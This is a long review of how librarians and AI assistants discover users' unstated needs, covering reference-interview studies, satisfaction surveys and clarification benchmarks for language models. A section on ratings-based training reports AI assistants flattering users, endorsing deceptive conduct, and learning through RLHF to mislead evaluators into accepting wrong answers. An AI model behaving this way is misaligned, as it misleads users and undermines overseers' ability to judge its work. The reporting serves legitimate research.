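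Another set of codes covers what the clarification was about, such as the topic, the sources the user had already tried, or how much material the user needed. The scheme codes corrections separately, as when a librarian asked whether a user meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal, and the user replied that he meant John Stevens III, the father of American railroads. It also separates users' own questions from those a teacher or employer had given them.

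The hardest code to apply is the one for conversations in which no clarification was necessary. In the example given, a user could not find a court form online and received a link to it, which was probably all the user needed. But the coder has only the wording and must take the question at face value, as the librarian did, so a conversation with someone who asked for the wrong form by its correct name would receive the same code.

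*Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* (Logan, Barrett and Pagotto, 2019) cites an earlier study at Carnegie Mellon University in which librarians asked open clarifying questions in 17 percent of chats and closed ones in 46 percent. Some chats may have included both, so the share with at least one was between 46 and 63 percent. Nilsen's rate of 53 percent, from only 15 chats, falls in that range. At Texas A&M University, staff restated the question and asked the user to confirm it in only 10 percent of chats.

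Logan and colleagues then examined whether users were more satisfied when they were asked clarifying questions. They used transcripts from Ontario universities' shared chat service, which handled 9,424 chats in the second half of 2016. They coded all 217 chats whose users gave at least one neutral or negative answer in the exit survey, and a random 256 of those whose users gave only positive answers. With ten other behaviors held constant, asking a clarifying question was associated with roughly double the odds that a user would be neutral or dissatisfied. For example, if 12 percent of users were neutral or dissatisfied without a clarifying question, doubling the odds would raise that to about 21 percent.

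The link between operators' questions and dissatisfaction seems to contradict the Canadian visits, in which a missing interview was one of the three common complaints. The most likely explanation is that operators ask more when a request is confusing or difficult, and that difficult requests disappoint people whatever the operator does. The analysis did not control for difficulty. Logan and colleagues, who still consider the questions necessary, suggest that some users may also dislike having to type out an explanation. Dissatisfaction was also more common in chats with a transfer to another operator or a referral elsewhere, and less common in chats with a professional tone, signs of interest or an ending that both sides had agreed to. Together, the eleven behaviors identified the dissatisfied users only moderately well, classifying 68.5 percent of the chats correctly, compared with 54 percent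 if every user were classified as satisfied.

Experts can also judge a record without relying on the user's opinion. Nancy Van House and Thomas Childers used the California panel of reference experts to do this in 1984. The questions could be as open-ended as a request for background information on Tolkien, an example Childers gives in his paper in Allen's collection.

But the questions came to the state's reference service from other libraries, which had already spoken to the users. If a local librarian had taken a question at face value, the panel would judge the answer against that version. An excellent Tolkien bibliography would presumably earn high marks even if the user had only wanted to know what order to read the books in. The panel could detect a poor search or an incomplete answer, but it knew no more about what the user needed than the librarians who answered.

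### Reading an unmet need from a log

People who searched library catalogs without a librarian had an early version of the same problem. Nordlie compared his taped conversations with logs from a catalog terminal at the Oslo public library, which recorded 1,002 queries in 173 sessions. One user searched for Britain, got 545 references, and then tried "Witan", the council of nobles in England before the Norman conquest, followed by terms for a crown council, the British monarchy and parliament. The user never stated the need in a single query, but the queries together suggest an interest in medieval British government. Nordlie judged that only about a quarter of subject searches began with a term that matched how specific the user's interest was.

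Forty-five percent of the subject searches at the terminal failed. In the taped conversations, fewer than 10 percent of users failed, though Nordlie counted users as successful if they left with something and expressed some satisfaction. The catalog didn't help people whose first term was too broad, and an observer could often tell what they wanted well before they found it.

Researchers read the logs of AI assistants in a similar way. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, look for three signs that an assistant has misunderstood:

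- In a repair, the user corrects the assistant directly, for instance by saying that the code should be in JavaScript and not Python.
- In a reformulation, the user asks for the same thing again in other words.
- In a restart, the user abandons the chat and opens a new one within thirty minutes with a corrected or reworded version of the earlier request.

A repair is the clearest of these signs, because the user says what went wrong. A reformulation might only mean that the user wants a second answer to choose from. An abandoned chat is the hardest to interpret, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they have given up. The restart rule resolves some of these cases, but it requires a log that identifies users, and it misses anyone who moves to a search engine or asks a colleague.

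Shaikh and colleagues used real conversations with AI assistants from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The language model GPT-4o-mini labeled each message. A company could label its private logs the same way and publish the counts without letting researchers read the conversations, though someone would still have to check a sample of the labels.

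Users made repairs in 18 percent of their messages to the AI assistants and reformulated in 5 percent. With human assistants, the rates were 3 and 4 percent. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions were restarts. The paper says this is higher than the repair rate within conversations, which conflicts with the 18 percent figure above, so one of the figures or the comparison must be wrong.

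The paper's best-known result is that the models were three times less likely to clarify than humans. The humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6 percent of their messages, against 2 percent for the models. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their messages, so by this measure the models clarified about as often as human assistants. The more notable result is how often the models' users had to clarify. The rates are also low enough for labeling errors to matter. If the labeler wrongly marked one assistant message in fifty as a clarification, those errors alone could account for the whole 2 percent.

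The evidence on follow-ups is stronger. In this study, a follow-up is a message that builds on the previous one, such as a user's request to make a story longer, not a librarian's closing question about whether the user got what they needed. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The AI assistants instead gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants.

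A long answer can partly replace a clarifying question. An answer that covers several things the user might have meant is more likely to happen to meet a need the user didn't state. This works reasonably well for someone who asks about a drug and would also like to know its side effects, but badly when there are many possible needs or the user cannot tell which part of the answer applies.

Problems also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the first user message labeled for such signs contained one 12 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for messages that came after a problem. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures leading to later ones, but it could equally be that some requests are harder than others. If a fifth of chats had a 40 percent chance of a problem at every message, the rest had a 5 percent chance, and no problem caused another, the overall rate would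 be 12 percent and the rate after a first problem would be 28 percent, close to the 30 percent in WildChat. An early clarifying question would help prevent later problems if early failures cause them, but if the requests themselves are harder, it would help only to the extent that it made them easier.

### Whether the wording gives the need away

If an assistant can tell from a request's wording that it is likely to go wrong, it can ask questions only of the users who need them. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user's next message would show a problem, a clarification, a follow-up or none of these, using only the current message. The model scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.51. The task is hard partly because the user's next message also depends on the assistant's reply, which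 the model was not given. Still, the result is consistent with the trouble librarians have with precise requests that rest on a wrong guess.

The researchers then built a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 requests, from the messages for which the prediction was correct and most confident. The requests include "I need to remove a heart" and snippets of code with no instructions. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked an appropriate question or offered a suitable follow-up in only 2.2 percent of the cases that called for one. In the cases that called for neither, they correctly did neither 96 percent of the time. All seven were less accurate overall than random guessing. The accuracy of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose to 54 percent when the prediction was used to decide when to add an instruction to ask.

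The models could evidently ask questions but did not do so by default. They all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 2.2 percent rate may not apply to the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The test consists of the clearest cases, so it cannot show how often ordinary requests need a question.

### Needs that leave no trace

A hidden need appears in these records only if someone asks about it or the user mentions it. The observed rate of changed questions is therefore the share of users with a hidden need multiplied by the chance that the need comes up. If 40 percent of users have a hidden need and half of those needs come up, the observed rate is 20 percent.

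The observed rate of mismatch between requests and needs therefore depends on the listener as well as the users. A library that trains its staff to ask users more about what they need may see the rate rise from 20 to 30 percent and conclude that its users have become vaguer. If an AI assistant never asks, and its answers are plausible enough that nobody objects, nearly everyone in its log will seem to have typed exactly what they meant. A company that treats a low rate of corrections as a sign of success could reward an assistant for not asking. Replaying logged requests to a new model has the same weakness, because the log doesn't record what the users needed.

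Records of conversations can also overstate the gap, because some changes during a conversation reflect new interests rather than hidden needs. For example, a user may see a book on the shelf and decide to ask about that instead. Nordlie's transcripts include both kinds of change, as would most logs. Still, the records probably understate the gap overall, because they miss every need that users never mention, while a new interest can be mistaken for a hidden need only if the user says something about it.

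Researchers can learn some of the needs missing from a recorded conversation by asking users about them separately. The terminal in Oslo showed users a questionnaire before and after each search, so Nordlie learned some things about their purposes that the search terms did not contain. An AI company could similarly ask a random sample of users about their purpose before they type a request. This would reveal mismatches even in chats that ended without complaint, though it might also prompt people to write clearer requests than usual.

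## What satisfaction ratings miss

Most services that seek feedback from users ask whether they were satisfied. In the autumn of 1985, a library system in North Carolina ran a covert test that compared users' satisfaction with the accuracy of the answers they received. Its assistant director, Patsy Hansel, described the test in North Carolina Libraries (1986). Nine volunteers posed as users for two weeks and returned 162 usable forms. Hansel and a colleague judged that staff had given the correct answer, or a referral to the best source, 74.7 percent of the time. But the volunteers said they would have been satisfied with 90.1 percent of the responses, and in 96.6 percent of cases they would recommend the library to others.

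These figures imply that many volunteers were satisfied with encounters that failed. If all of them answered the satisfaction question, they were dissatisfied with only 16 of the 162 encounters. Since 41 encounters fell short of Hansel's standard, at least 25 of those, or about three in five, must have satisfied the volunteer. Staff gave a wrong answer or gave up in 24 encounters, and at least eight of these must also have satisfied the volunteer.

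The errors were hard to spot. One staff member said that guests need not bring a gift to a christening and cited the *World Book* encyclopedia, but Hansel could find nothing on the subject there. Another twice gave the title of a prize-winning children's book as *Dear Mrs. Henshaw* instead of *Dear Mr. Henshaw*. Both replies sound like proper answers, so a user would have to check another source to learn that they were wrong.

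This makes satisfaction a poor guide to changes in accuracy. Let *a* be the share of correct answers, *q* the share of users satisfied with a correct answer, and *w* the share satisfied with anything less. The overall satisfaction rate is then

*aq* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

In Hansel's test, *w* was at least 0.61, and the gap between *q* and *w* was at most 0.39. If *q* and *w* stayed the same, raising accuracy by 10 points would raise satisfaction by at most 3.9 points. With 162 forms, the margin of error on a satisfaction rate of 90 percent is about 4.6 points. The library could therefore have eliminated two-fifths of its failures without a detectable improvement in its ratings.

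### Manner, expectations and goodwill

One volunteer explained a favorable rating with the comment "not discouraged—young lady was polite and sincere". The volunteers were also unusually well disposed toward the library, because Hansel's colleague had recruited them from its board of trustees and its Friends group. Some trustees had questioned the need for a test because they were sure the service was excellent. The form asked volunteers whether they would have been satisfied if the need had been real. Real users might have been harsher, since people forgive a poor answer more easily when the question doesn't matter to them.

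The real users in Albany, however, were no harsher. Of the 100 people Jardine surveyed, 94 said they had received a satisfactory answer, and about 72 percent of those were "very satisfied" with the librarian. Five of the other six were very satisfied too. Six people are too few for a comparison, but nothing suggests that the lack of an answer lowered their ratings. Three of them said that the information was unavailable and that the librarian was not to blame. That is fair if the information really was unavailable, but users usually have only the librarian's word for it. Staff in Hernon and McClure's covert test sometimes said that information was unavailable when it was not.

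Satisfaction ratings also depend on what users expect. Hansel quotes Herbert White, who suggested in 1980 that users accept a five-week wait for a book from another library because librarians have told them it is reasonable. If people judge a service against what they are used to, a library that has been mediocre for years may earn the same ratings as a good one. Its ratings may even fall after it improves, once its users have learned to expect more.

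In *Models of User Satisfaction* (1993), Rachel Applegate called satisfaction with a poor result a "false positive" and described three models of satisfaction. Material satisfaction depends on the quality of what the user received. The other two models concern how the user feels about it, a feeling that has a single source in one model and several in the other, including the setting and the user's expectations. Applegate thought the model with several sources best explained false positives.

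How far a manager can trust the ratings depends on what determines users' satisfaction. If it depended only on the quality of the answer, ratings might be too high everywhere but would still rank the better library first. If it also depends on other things, such as the librarian's manner, a charming librarian who is often wrong can be rated higher than a brusque one who is usually right.

People can be satisfied with poor search results even when no librarian is there to be polite to them. F. W. Lancaster and colleagues reported in 1994 that students and faculty who searched a CD-ROM database themselves found only about a third of the really important items, yet many were satisfied. They could not see the articles they had missed, and Lancaster suspected that the new technology had also impressed them.

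### Who fills in the survey

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Bunge warns in *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success* that users with the strongest feelings may be the most likely to respond. When someone asked users in person in Albany, fewer than a tenth refused. A survey that pops up at the end of an online chat is much easier to ignore, and usually most people do.

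Suppose that 20 percent of users reply to a survey and 90 percent of those are satisfied. If none of the users who didn't reply were satisfied, the true rate would be 18 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 98 percent. The true rate is probably not close to either extreme, but it can't be determined from the survey. Collecting ten thousand replies instead of a hundred does not narrow this range if four-fifths of users still don't reply.

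### Two forms for every question

Charles Bunge and Marjorie Murfin designed a better survey in the 1980s. After each question at the desk, the librarian tore apart a pair of forms that shared a code, gave one to the user and kept the other. The user answered separate questions about the information and the service, then dropped the form in a box on the way out. The librarian recorded whether the answer had been found, partly found or not found, how long the search took, and whether the desk was busy. A computer matched the forms. Public libraries got both forms back for 93 percent of questions, and academic libraries for 85 percent.

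Bunge and Murfin counted a reference question as a success only if the user reported finding just what they wanted and being completely satisfied with the information or materials. By September 1990, libraries had used the forms for about 11,000 reference questions.

| | 42 public libraries | 48 academic libraries |
|---|---|---|
| User found just what was wanted and was completely satisfied | 60.0% | 56.3% |
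| The same, plus users who found approximately what they wanted | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Librarian recorded that the answer was found | 72.1% | 68.5% |
| User and librarian agreed on the outcome | 67.7% | 65.0% |

Under the strict standard, librarians only had to record that they had found the answer, while users also had to be completely satisfied with it. By that standard, librarians overestimated their success by about 12 points. When users who found approximately what they wanted are also counted as successes, the two groups' averages differ by about one point.

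The paired forms show that librarians could tell to some extent how an encounter had gone but were often wrong about individual users. The librarian and the user agreed on two-thirds of the encounters. They would have agreed about half the time even if they had filled in their forms without regard to what had happened, because both groups usually reported success. A library that surveyed the two groups separately could not see these disagreements, and might conclude from the averages that its staff knew when they had succeeded.

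Bunge also found that users and librarians agreed 79 percent of the time in the nine most successful public libraries and 64 percent in the nine least successful. He took this as a sign of poorer communication in the weaker libraries. He may be right, but part of the difference follows from the success rates themselves. When nearly every encounter succeeds, both people will usually tick "found", even if the librarian has no idea what the user is thinking.

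Better evidence of misunderstanding comes from questions in which users asked for just "something" or "anything" on a topic. Such broad requests are the most likely to need an interview. By the strict standard, public libraries satisfied 59.6 percent of these users, close to their overall rate. Academic libraries satisfied only 48.8 percent, and their librarians had noticeably more trouble communicating with them.

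Hansel later used the forms at her own library and described one case in North Carolina Libraries (1990). A woman asked about government grants. Hansel asked her some questions, decided the woman wasn't sure what she wanted, and gave her a reference book to start with. When the woman returned the book and handed in her form, Hansel asked whether she had found what she needed. The woman said yes, but she had marked "no" on the form.

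The woman admitted on paper what she would not tell the librarian in person. A follow-up question is still worth asking, because some users will accept the offer of more help. But a service that counts the spoken replies as successes will overstate how often it meets users' needs.

### The resemblance to the 55 percent rule

Bunge and Murfin's rates of 56 and 60 percent may not independently support the 55 percent rule, because the similarity may be a coincidence, as it was with Whitlatch's user reports. For example, staff might answer 55 of 100 questions correctly, but 15 of those answers might be of no use to the person who asked, and 15 of the other 45 users might leave happy with a wrong answer. Checking the answers and asking the users would then both give 55 percent, though the two methods would disagree about 30 of the 100 users.

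The match also depends on the strict standard. If we include users who found approximately what they wanted, both rates are near 70 percent. Hansel also reports that 85 percent of the questions in Bunge and Murfin's program were not strictly factual, whereas the covert tests consisted mostly of questions about facts and bibliographic details.

It is unclear from the forms whether librarians do worse on factual or non-factual questions. Bunge told Hansel that they did worse on non-factual ones. But in his figures for academic libraries, requests for facts or statistics succeeded 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for all questions. The categories may not match, since a request for an address or a definition could be factual without counting as "facts or statistics".

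The two methods' results differ sharply for questions about government documents. *My mother can't quite understand why I decided to go to library school* (Dilevko, 2000) compares them. At one academic library in North Carolina, the paired forms gave a success rate of 72.3 percent. In a covert test of 104 Canadian libraries, staff answered 29.3 percent of 488 questions completely, and 42.4 percent at least partially. Dilevko suggests that users filling in a form may unconsciously feel that the library expects a positive review.

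That may explain some of the gap, but the libraries, countries and questions also differed, and the North Carolina library may simply have been good. To measure how much the forms overstate a service's quality, researchers would have to check the answers that real users rated, which Bunge and Murfin did not do.

### What ratings can catch

Ratings do have advantages over covert tests, because they cost little and cover the questions people actually bring. A user may miss a wrong date but will notice that a book is on the wrong subject, so a low rating is better evidence of a problem than a high rating is of success.

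Ratings also pick up unfriendly or inattentive service, which checking answers against a key does not. Jardine recalls asking a pharmacist for cough syrup. He was slow to notice her and almost surly. She left with the right medicine but doubted she would go back to him. A library that treats people this way may score well for accuracy even as its users stop asking questions.

A librarian's manner can even be a clue to accuracy. At Illinois State, the student proxies, who didn't know the answers, rated each librarian on 28 aspects of attitude. Lancaster, Elzy and Nourie report in Allen's collection that the two floors with the least accurate answers also had the lowest attitude ratings. There were only five floors, and the students asked different questions on each, but a manager who had only the ratings would have looked for problems on the right floors.

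The ratings are most useful when the form asks about the information and the service separately. In tests of the paired forms, users' replies to the two kinds of question measured distinct things. Bunge also advises offering "partly" as a reply, since both users and librarians are reluctant to call a well-meant effort a failure.

### When ratings train the assistant

AI companies also collect ratings, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. A library can ignore its ratings or use them to coach its staff, but an AI company can use them to train the model, which then learns to give the kinds of answers people approve of. If users approve of answers that sound right or please them, training will produce more of those too.

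OpenAI ran into this problem on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the model. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once,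 its account does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Experiments show more directly that people prefer flattering assistants. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more neutral assistant. Those who used the flattering one were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

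Durrance's measure, willingness to return, would therefore have favored the assistant that gave more one-sided advice. The experiments measured only what people intended to do. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, but they had told only their own side, and an assistant that simply agreed could not determine from that whether they were right.

Training on approval can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after the model was trained on human approval. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percent on questions about a long text and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

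One remedy is to evaluate help after people have used it. In 1976 the information scientist Dagobert Soergel argued that a search system should be judged by whether people then do better at their task, not by how satisfied they are when the results arrive. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI training. In its main example, an assistant helps a customer choose a product. A customer who rates the advice immediately may reward a confident claim that the product has some feature, but one who rates it after the purchase knows whether the claim was true. In a study with real people, models trained on simulated after-purchase ratings helped users reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings, and users were also more satisfied with them.

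*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found a similar contrast in real use. Users gave more favorable ratings than usual to conversations that might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on the assistant's words against their own values or judgment. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations favorably. Asking them for a rating later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

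## AI assistants tested on requests that leave the goal unstated

User ratings don't reflect what the user fails to notice. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the user's goal themselves, hiding part of it from the AI assistant, and checking the result against the whole goal. This is a staged question in which a simulated user, a language model told to play a user with that goal, replaces the human proxy. The simulated user reveals the hidden part only if the assistant asks about it. Because simulated users cost little, a test can include hundreds of goals, whereas the Brigham Young study had fifteen.

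### How a benchmark hides a goal

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on travel planning. In each of its 471 scenarios, the assistant must arrange two to four parts of a trip, such as a flight, a hotel or a rental car. The user has two to four preferences about each part, but opens by describing only the basic trip and asking for the cheapest suitable options.

The assistant can search a mock database, which returns 18 options for each part of the trip. Three satisfy all the user's preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are absurd or irrelevant, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The assistant earns 1 point for the cheapest suitable option, 0.8 for either of the other two, and nothing for the rest. Its score is the average over all parts of the trip.

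The model GPT-4o plays the user. If the assistant asks a concrete question about one of the user's preferences, the user gives an indirect hint. A user who wants a direct flight might say they keep a tight schedule and like to keep travel time short. If the assistant asks whether the user has any preferences for the car, the user complains that the question is too vague. After three turns without a useful question, the user volunteers a preference, which the Brigham Young proxies were not allowed to do.

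In one published transcript, the model Qwen3-32B plans a trip to San Francisco. It first asks about the hotel, car and restaurant together, and the user objects that this is too general. It tries again with examples, including hotel parking, and the user says it is reassuring to know the car is well taken care of. The assistant infers that the user wants parking and finds three hotels that have it, the cheapest being the Sunset Retreat at $1,280. It asks whether ratings or room types matter. The user likes ratings of around 7 and asks about the rooms. The assistant compares a king room at the Sunset Retreat with a double room at the Vista Point Lodge, which costs $1,390. The user says the double room sounds flexible, so the assistant picks the Vista Point Lodge and earns the full point.

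An assistant that had chosen the cheapest hotel with parking would have scored zero. But the transcript also shows how the test can be too lenient. The assistant earned full marks after learning only three of the user's four hotel preferences, and the last hint practically named the right hotel. Offering a user two finalists is a sensible way to find out what they want, but their answer leaves little to interpret.

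The user's rules can also produce inconsistent results. In another transcript, Claude Sonnet 4 asks about airlines, baggage and amenities in one question, and the user calls it too vague. Two turns later, the model asks about airlines alone and learns that the user likes United.

The best scores in 2025 were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4. Picking at random from the 18 options would average 0.14, and picking at random after ruling out the five absurd or irrelevant ones would average 0.20. Five of the eleven models scored below 0.20. All of these models are now out of date, but it is still hard to tell understanding from guessing on this test. When the models could offer several options for each part of the trip, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, but the share of preferences it learned fell from 27 to 15 percent.

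### Coding agents and missing details

Tests on computer code avoid some of this ambiguity, because researchers can run the finished program. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, usually by removing code snippets and error messages. Coding agents, which edit and run programs on their own, then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who answered questions using only the full report.

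When the instructions required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports. Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54 percent as many as it did with the full reports. Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it could not find there. Librarians can rarely work this way, because the catalog does not record a user's purpose.

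The agents were worse at deciding whether to ask. In a second experiment they received either the full or the short report at random, and could ask or not:

- Claude Sonnet 4, told that it could ask if anything was unclear, failed to ask about 44 percent of the short reports and asked needlessly about 8 percent of the full ones. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, those rates fell to 18 and 3 percent.
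- Llama 3.1 70B, given the same strong encouragement, asked about more than 90 percent of both kinds of report.
- Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

A score on such a test therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a company that deploys the model may give it different instructions. The short reports were also vaguer than most incomplete reports from real people, which tend to include some code or an error message, so missing information may be harder to notice in real reports.

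In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid the gaps deeper, so that an agent would usually find them only after starting work. Each of the 300 tasks has three to five gaps. In a database task, the agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a race with no definition of "quick". The researchers discarded any task that models could solve more than 5 percent of the time without asking, which almost eliminates lucky guesses.

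Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39 percent when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 to 5 percent. On the programming tasks, no model solved much more than 10 percent when it had to ask.

These drops make the questioning look worse than it was, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. Claude resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, which have an average of 3.8 gaps each. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all of them in about 15 percent of attempts and solve about 40 percent of tasks within three attempts, which is almost exactly its score. The rule is fairer for database queries, which one wrong definition can ruin, than for travel, where someone may be content with a hotel that meets three wishes out of four.

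### Results from 2026

Newer tests start from requests that people have typed. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) takes complete requests from the logs of a commercial assistant and removes information in two stages. For example, one request is to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first stage removes the goal, so that the user asks the assistant to "work on" the article but still wants five bullet points on the economics. The second leaves only "Help me work on this article". The test has 250 requests in each version, and the table gives the share of requests that each model answered with a question.

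| Model | Goal removed | Goal and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | not given |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The scoring counts every unasked question in the first two columns as a mistake, but some of the guesses were reasonable. For example, most people asked to work on an article in five bullet points would summarize it. Zhang and colleagues also scored how fully each answer covered the original request without adding assumptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unmodified Qwen scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when only the goal was missing, and 0.38 when details were missing too. Leaving out only the goal therefore lowered its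 score by less than a fifth.

Models ask users questions more often in some settings than in others, so the low rates in the table are not necessarily fixed properties of the models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 incomplete workplace tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

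Whether an agent notices a gap in a request also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, in a full version and in versions with an unclear goal, context or constraint. Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. In a scheduling task, for instance, one request left out a ban on accessing certain material. The agent could finish the job without knowing about the ban, so nothing prompted it to stop and ask.

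Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so when an agent rightly paused to ask about its goal, its task counted as unfinished. This exaggerates the harm from unclear goals. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions would let the agents finish much of the remaining work but prevent few of the violations.

A correct choice also doesn't prove that an agent knew what the user meant, so success rates can overstate how often agents understand requests. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents chose items on websites for users whose surroundings they could see in first-person images. On tasks that called for clarification, four models chose correctly in 78 of 112 runs (70 percent). In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. Only three of the 78 came after an answer that settled which item the user meant.

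### When the agent has heard the request

Another 2026 test suggests that asking users more questions would recover only part of what they lose by wording tasks themselves. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A simulated user with a detailed profile, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge, reworded each task and answered the model's questions. On average, the models met 69 percent of a task's requirements with the original wording and 44 percent with the user's.

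Of the runs that lost points, only 17 percent lost them solely because of requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent acted on what the user had said but got something wrong. In another 11 percent, the user had asked to review a draft first, and the agent correctly stopped before the final step that the scoring required.

Most of the loss seems to come from acting wrongly on a known need rather than from failing to discover it. But a requirement counted as mentioned even if the user described it only loosely, so some of the 60 percent may be misunderstandings that a good question would have prevented.

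Only 24 percent of the 609 questions the agents asked concerned something the user had left out. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average on the reworded tasks fell from 43 to 42 percent. Forcing an agent to ask a question does not ensure that it asks about what is missing.

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) and *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) cast language models as reference librarians to look for systematic differences in how the models treat different users. The 2026 audit generated its questions from templates, including requests for step-by-step help with printing a document or uploading a résumé. This design gives the user no need beyond the typed request, so a reference interview could not improve the answer. The audit therefore cannot show whether a model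 would discover that a person uploading a résumé needs help writing one.

### Training an assistant to ask

Training an assistant on ratings of single replies does little to encourage clarifying questions, because a question delays the answer and its benefit comes later. Several training methods therefore reward a question for its effect on the rest of the conversation. In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed doing this by modeling future turns. CollabLLM, from 2025, rewards individual turns for their later effect and runs a simulated user throughout training.

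Rongyu Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method, which produced the last row of the table, prepares the conversations in advance to save computation. At each point in a conversation, a strong model proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The value of a question is

*i* + average of (*F* − *λL*),

where *i* is immediate credit for the facts it draws out, *F* is how well the final answer covers the full request, *L* is the length of the conversation, and *λ* is the penalty for each turn. The average is over ways the conversation might continue. The method then trains the assistant to favor the questions with the highest value at each point.

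When someone wants a laptop recommendation, asking about color or about use may reveal only one fact either way, but knowing the use could lead to a much better recommendation, while knowing the color may not narrow the choice. The second term gives credit for that difference. Without it, the trained model's coverage scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07, so looking ahead helped moderately.

The full training raised Qwen's coverage from 0.49 to 0.64 when the goal was missing and from 0.38 to 0.67 when details were missing too. Coverage of complete requests also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the trained model asked questions about only 5 percent of them. The training must also have taught it to write answers that do better under this scoring rule, so some of the gain on vague requests probably came from that rather than from asking questions.

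Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions. The reward balanced the share of gaps the model found against the share of its questions that were relevant. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. This suggests that what the model learned can carry over to new kinds of tasks, at least when the user is as cooperative as the simulated one.

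### What a needless question costs

Any assistant could find nearly every hidden goal by asking about everything, so a good test has to penalize irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the share of gaps resolved and the share of questions that were relevant. If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, those shares are 80 percent and 8 percent, and its score is 14.5 percent.

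*LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks, separately labels questions the assistant asks when the answers are already in the request. A user will notice those immediately. It is harder to say whether a question is needless when the request doesn't contain the answer but knowing it would change nothing.

The number of questions an assistant asks is only a rough measure of the burden on the user. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When one conversation had more questions, they judged it more tiring overall in only 62.5 percent of their answers. When both had the same number of questions, they judged the conversation whose questions were less worth asking, by the paper's measure, to be more tiring in 75 percent of the answers that were not ties. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and a user waiting for an answer may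 be less patient.

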